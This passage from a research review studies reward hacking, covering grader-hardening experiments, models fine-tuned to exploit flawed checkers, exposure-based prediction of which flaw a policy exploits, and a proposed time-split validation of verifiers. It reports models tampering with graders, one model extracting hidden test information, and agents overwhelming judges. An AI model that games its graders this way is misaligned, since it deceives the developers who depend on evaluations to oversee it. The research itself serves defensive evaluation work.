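### Stronger attackers in October

Zeng and colleagues changed the procedure. They first moved each grader into a separate environment with only the files it needed, so that an agent could no longer tamper with the grader directly. Each edit to a grader then had to pass a review, and the edited grader had to accept a collection of known valid solutions and a fresh honest attempt. On Terminal Bench, GPT-5.6-Luna hardened the graders, and three stronger models, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacked them. The table gives the results for Opus 5 on 102 tasks.

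| Grader | Own attacks that succeeded | Attacks with access to the grader's code | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| After 15 rounds without the checks on edits | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

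Separation alone prevented more than half of the successful attacks that did not use the code. Most of the remaining improvement came in the first five rounds. The checks on edits preserved valid solutions much better than the June loop had. In one case, the edited verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions, but a fresh attempt showed that the edit had broken a new solution that needed an extra file.

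Repeated searching also worked better than a single large repair. When the fixer received up to 15 exploits at once and its edit had to pass the same checks, 83.3% of Opus 5's attacks with access to the code still succeeded.

How well the defences hold against stronger attackers depends on whether the attackers have the code. Of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the fewest tasks honestly. Without the code, its attack success rate after hardening was 35% of its original rate, against 18% for Sol and 17% for Opus 5, so the defences worked at least as well on the more capable attackers. With the code, the order reversed, and the rates were 48% of the original for Gemini, 60% for Sol and 64% for Opus 5. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the results with the code may matter more in future, because many benchmarks publish their graders and METR has already caught Sol extracting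 hidden information about its tests.

Counting the tasks that withstood attack makes the result look more secure than it is. Opus 5 could originally exploit 295 tasks across the study's three benchmarks, and 201 of them withstood three attacks after hardening. But an exploit that works a third of the time would fail three times in a row on about 30% of tasks, so some of the 201 may still be exploitable. Sol also decided which attacks counted as exploits, including its own.

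The work cost about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, excluding some of the checks, so cost is unlikely to stop developers from repeating it with every new model. A more serious obstacle is that both versions of the loop need a solver that can do the task. They start by dropping tasks the solver can't do, which are the ones developers will most want to use to test a stronger policy.

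### Models trained to exploit graders

The attackers in these experiments cheated because the researchers told them to, but a future policy might cheat unprompted. To imitate such a policy, researchers can train a current model on examples of exploits and see whether it finds others.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a test bed for this kind of search with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker shows whether a solution that passed the flawed one is correct. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the kinds, then tested them on the other 13.

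After fine-tuning on known exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the unfamiliar ones when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used an exploit about 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for Qwen.

A stand-in for a future policy therefore has to match both its ability to find exploits and its tendency to use them. The tendency matters little if researchers only want to list a grader's flaws, because they can ask the stand-in to look for exploits. But if they want to predict how often a policy will cheat, using a stand-in from the wrong model family could make the estimate wrong by a factor of five or more.

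Fine-tuning also taught the models few new exploits, and mostly made them more reliable at ones they could already find when asked. A fine-tuned model is therefore a reasonable stand-in for an equally capable policy that is more inclined to cheat, but a poor stand-in for a more capable one.

The djinn figures may be too high for real graders, because the problem descriptions contain planted clues to each exploit. Some apparent exploits in the group's reinforcement learning runs were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the flawed checker's few tests missed. In those runs, Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to, so a developer using such a run as a safety test would have been reassured despite the checkers' flaws.

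In follow-up work, EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a model would exploit its grader while exploits were still too rare to observe. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits, had the copy begin a line of reasoning, and had the original model continue it. They then corrected for how unlikely the original model was to begin that way. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, possibly because the correction can count only the routes to an exploit that the copy happens to produce.

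### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A search can turn up more flaws than a developer has time to repair. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first when trained against a language-model judge. They multiplied three numbers to get a flaw's exposure:

exposure = N · p · a

N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the policy's answers that use the flaw, and a is the share of those that the judge accepts. The result is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

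Policies exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, they first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure, while in only 6 did they first exploit the flaw that the judge accepted most often. Policies exploited no flaw with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs. With 256 answers per step, a flaw has an exposure of 1.92 if it appears in 1% of answers and the judge accepts 75% of those.

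This helps explain why the policy trained by Huang and colleagues exploited a tuned answer checker but not the untuned version. On hard problems, Lyu and colleagues found that policies exploited the tuned checker in all three runs and the untuned one in one of three, with the same starting policies for both. The tuned checker accepted a single brace as the answer to 63% of problems and the untuned one to 13%, so the exploit earned reward more often with the tuned checker. Since one of the three runs with the untuned checker also failed, the single run without the exploit that Huang and colleagues reported may have been luck.

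Developers could run this audit on a new policy before training it. If a flaw appears in none of 4,000 sampled answers, it occurs in less than about 0.075% of the policy's answers, which puts its exposure below 0.2. But developers can count only flaws they know how to recognise. Lyu and colleagues used a list of 14, and had to fine-tune their small policy to produce them because only 19 of its 174,760 original answers contained one. Exposure also did not predict what came later: in several runs, a flaw that the judge accepted more often replaced the first one.

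A small training run can uncover flaws that nobody thought to test for. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, tested its verifier by altering correct solutions in ways that should or should not change the verdict. An agent trained with an early version of the verifier as its reward learned to submit increasingly complicated code that overwhelmed the judge. Adding a style check stopped this.

One training run without exploits is weak evidence that a checker is robust, though. The checker general-verifier held up when Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it, but in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) training against it collapsed in all five runs. When an answer was missing or cut off, the checker supplied one in its own reasoning and approved it. Testing with a small policy can also make a checker look more exploitable than it would be with a stronger one. With a different judge in the same study,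 a 7-billion-parameter policy solved more problems than a 0.5-billion-parameter one and relied less on exploits, although it still used some.

### Validation by time

All these methods use present models to guess what later ones will do. For a more direct test, researchers could build a verifier using only outputs from older models, freeze it, and measure its errors on outputs from models released since.

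No published study seems to do this across several generations of models. For a single training run, Wan and colleagues recommend comparing the verifier's error on outputs from the first and last checkpoints, with both sets labelled the same way. They also suggest scoring both checkpoints with a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against. If the training verifier's score rises by 20 points and the panel's by 5, the panel confirms a quarter of the gain. In robotics, the survey's subject, researchers have not yet systematically searched a learned verifier for outputs it wrongly accepts.

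*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* comes close to following the first recommendation. It compares each training judge with a reference panel every 25 steps, on 300 prompts each for medicine and science. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of the medical criteria that the stronger judge newly credited, and 19% to 28% of the scientific ones. These rates showed no upward trend, so this judge's errors were fairly stable over one run. However, outputs may change much more between model generations than over a few hundred training steps.

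### A design for a time-split study

The researchers would choose a cut-off date and give the verifier's builders only outputs from earlier models. They would then freeze everything that affects a verdict, including the prompt, the threshold and the underlying model. That model should have open weights, since a company can withdraw or change a model it hosts.

Every policy would attempt the same unpublished tasks. The tasks should be hard enough that the newest policies still fail often, and the main comparison should use only tasks that every policy has failed at least once. Experts would label old and new outputs together, without knowing which policy produced them or seeing the verifier's verdicts. Otherwise a change in labelling standards could look like a change in the verifier, as it may have in the tests of graders for computer-use agents.

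The number of labels depends mainly on how many wrong outputs the study needs. The table assumes equal numbers from an old and a new policy, one output per task, and an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

| Change in false positive rate | Wrong outputs per policy | Outputs to label if the policy succeeds 50% of the time | If it succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
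| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 4,600 | 11,600 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 860 | 2,200 |
| 10% to 30% | 60 | 120 | 300 |

Several outputs from the same task would add less information than the same number from different tasks. With four outputs per task and a correlation of 0.3 between their verdicts, the study would need 1.9 times as many outputs as it would with one per task.

A comparison of two policies cannot show a trend, however precise it is. The researchers would plot the false positive and false negative rates against each policy's true success rate. To be statistically significant, the correlation has to exceed 0.71 with eight policies but only 0.44 with 20. Twenty policies with 150 wrong outputs each would therefore use labels better than eight with 430. The policies should come from several families and include small recent models and large older ones, because release date and capability otherwise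 rise together.

At an average success rate of 60%, this means labelling 7,500 outputs, which would take 2,500 hours if two experts each spent ten minutes on every output. A first study could need less expert time by using maths problems with known whole-number answers and withholding those answers from the judges being tested. A program could supply the reference judgements by checking each output's final answer against the known one.

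Two additions would make the result more useful. One is a second verifier, built the same way with the same number of labels, but from newer models' outputs. If it clearly beats the frozen verifier on new outputs it has not seen, the frozen verifier is out of date and fresh labels would help. If both do equally badly, the new outputs are harder to judge and fresh labels are not enough. The other is to use the frozen verifier to choose the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64 outputs from each policy, which would separate the effect of a new policy from the effect of optimisation pressure.

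The researchers should publish a forecast based on the older models' results before looking at the newer models' results. They could then move the cut-off between older and newer models forward a few months and repeat this. If the forecasts are usually accurate one generation ahead but not two, developers would know roughly how often to revalidate their verifiers.

The same approach would work for hardened graders. Zhong and colleagues released theirs in June, so anyone can attack them with each new model, using the same instructions and number of attempts each time. The attacking models should have no internet access, because the repairs are now public. Later models may still have seen the repairs in training.
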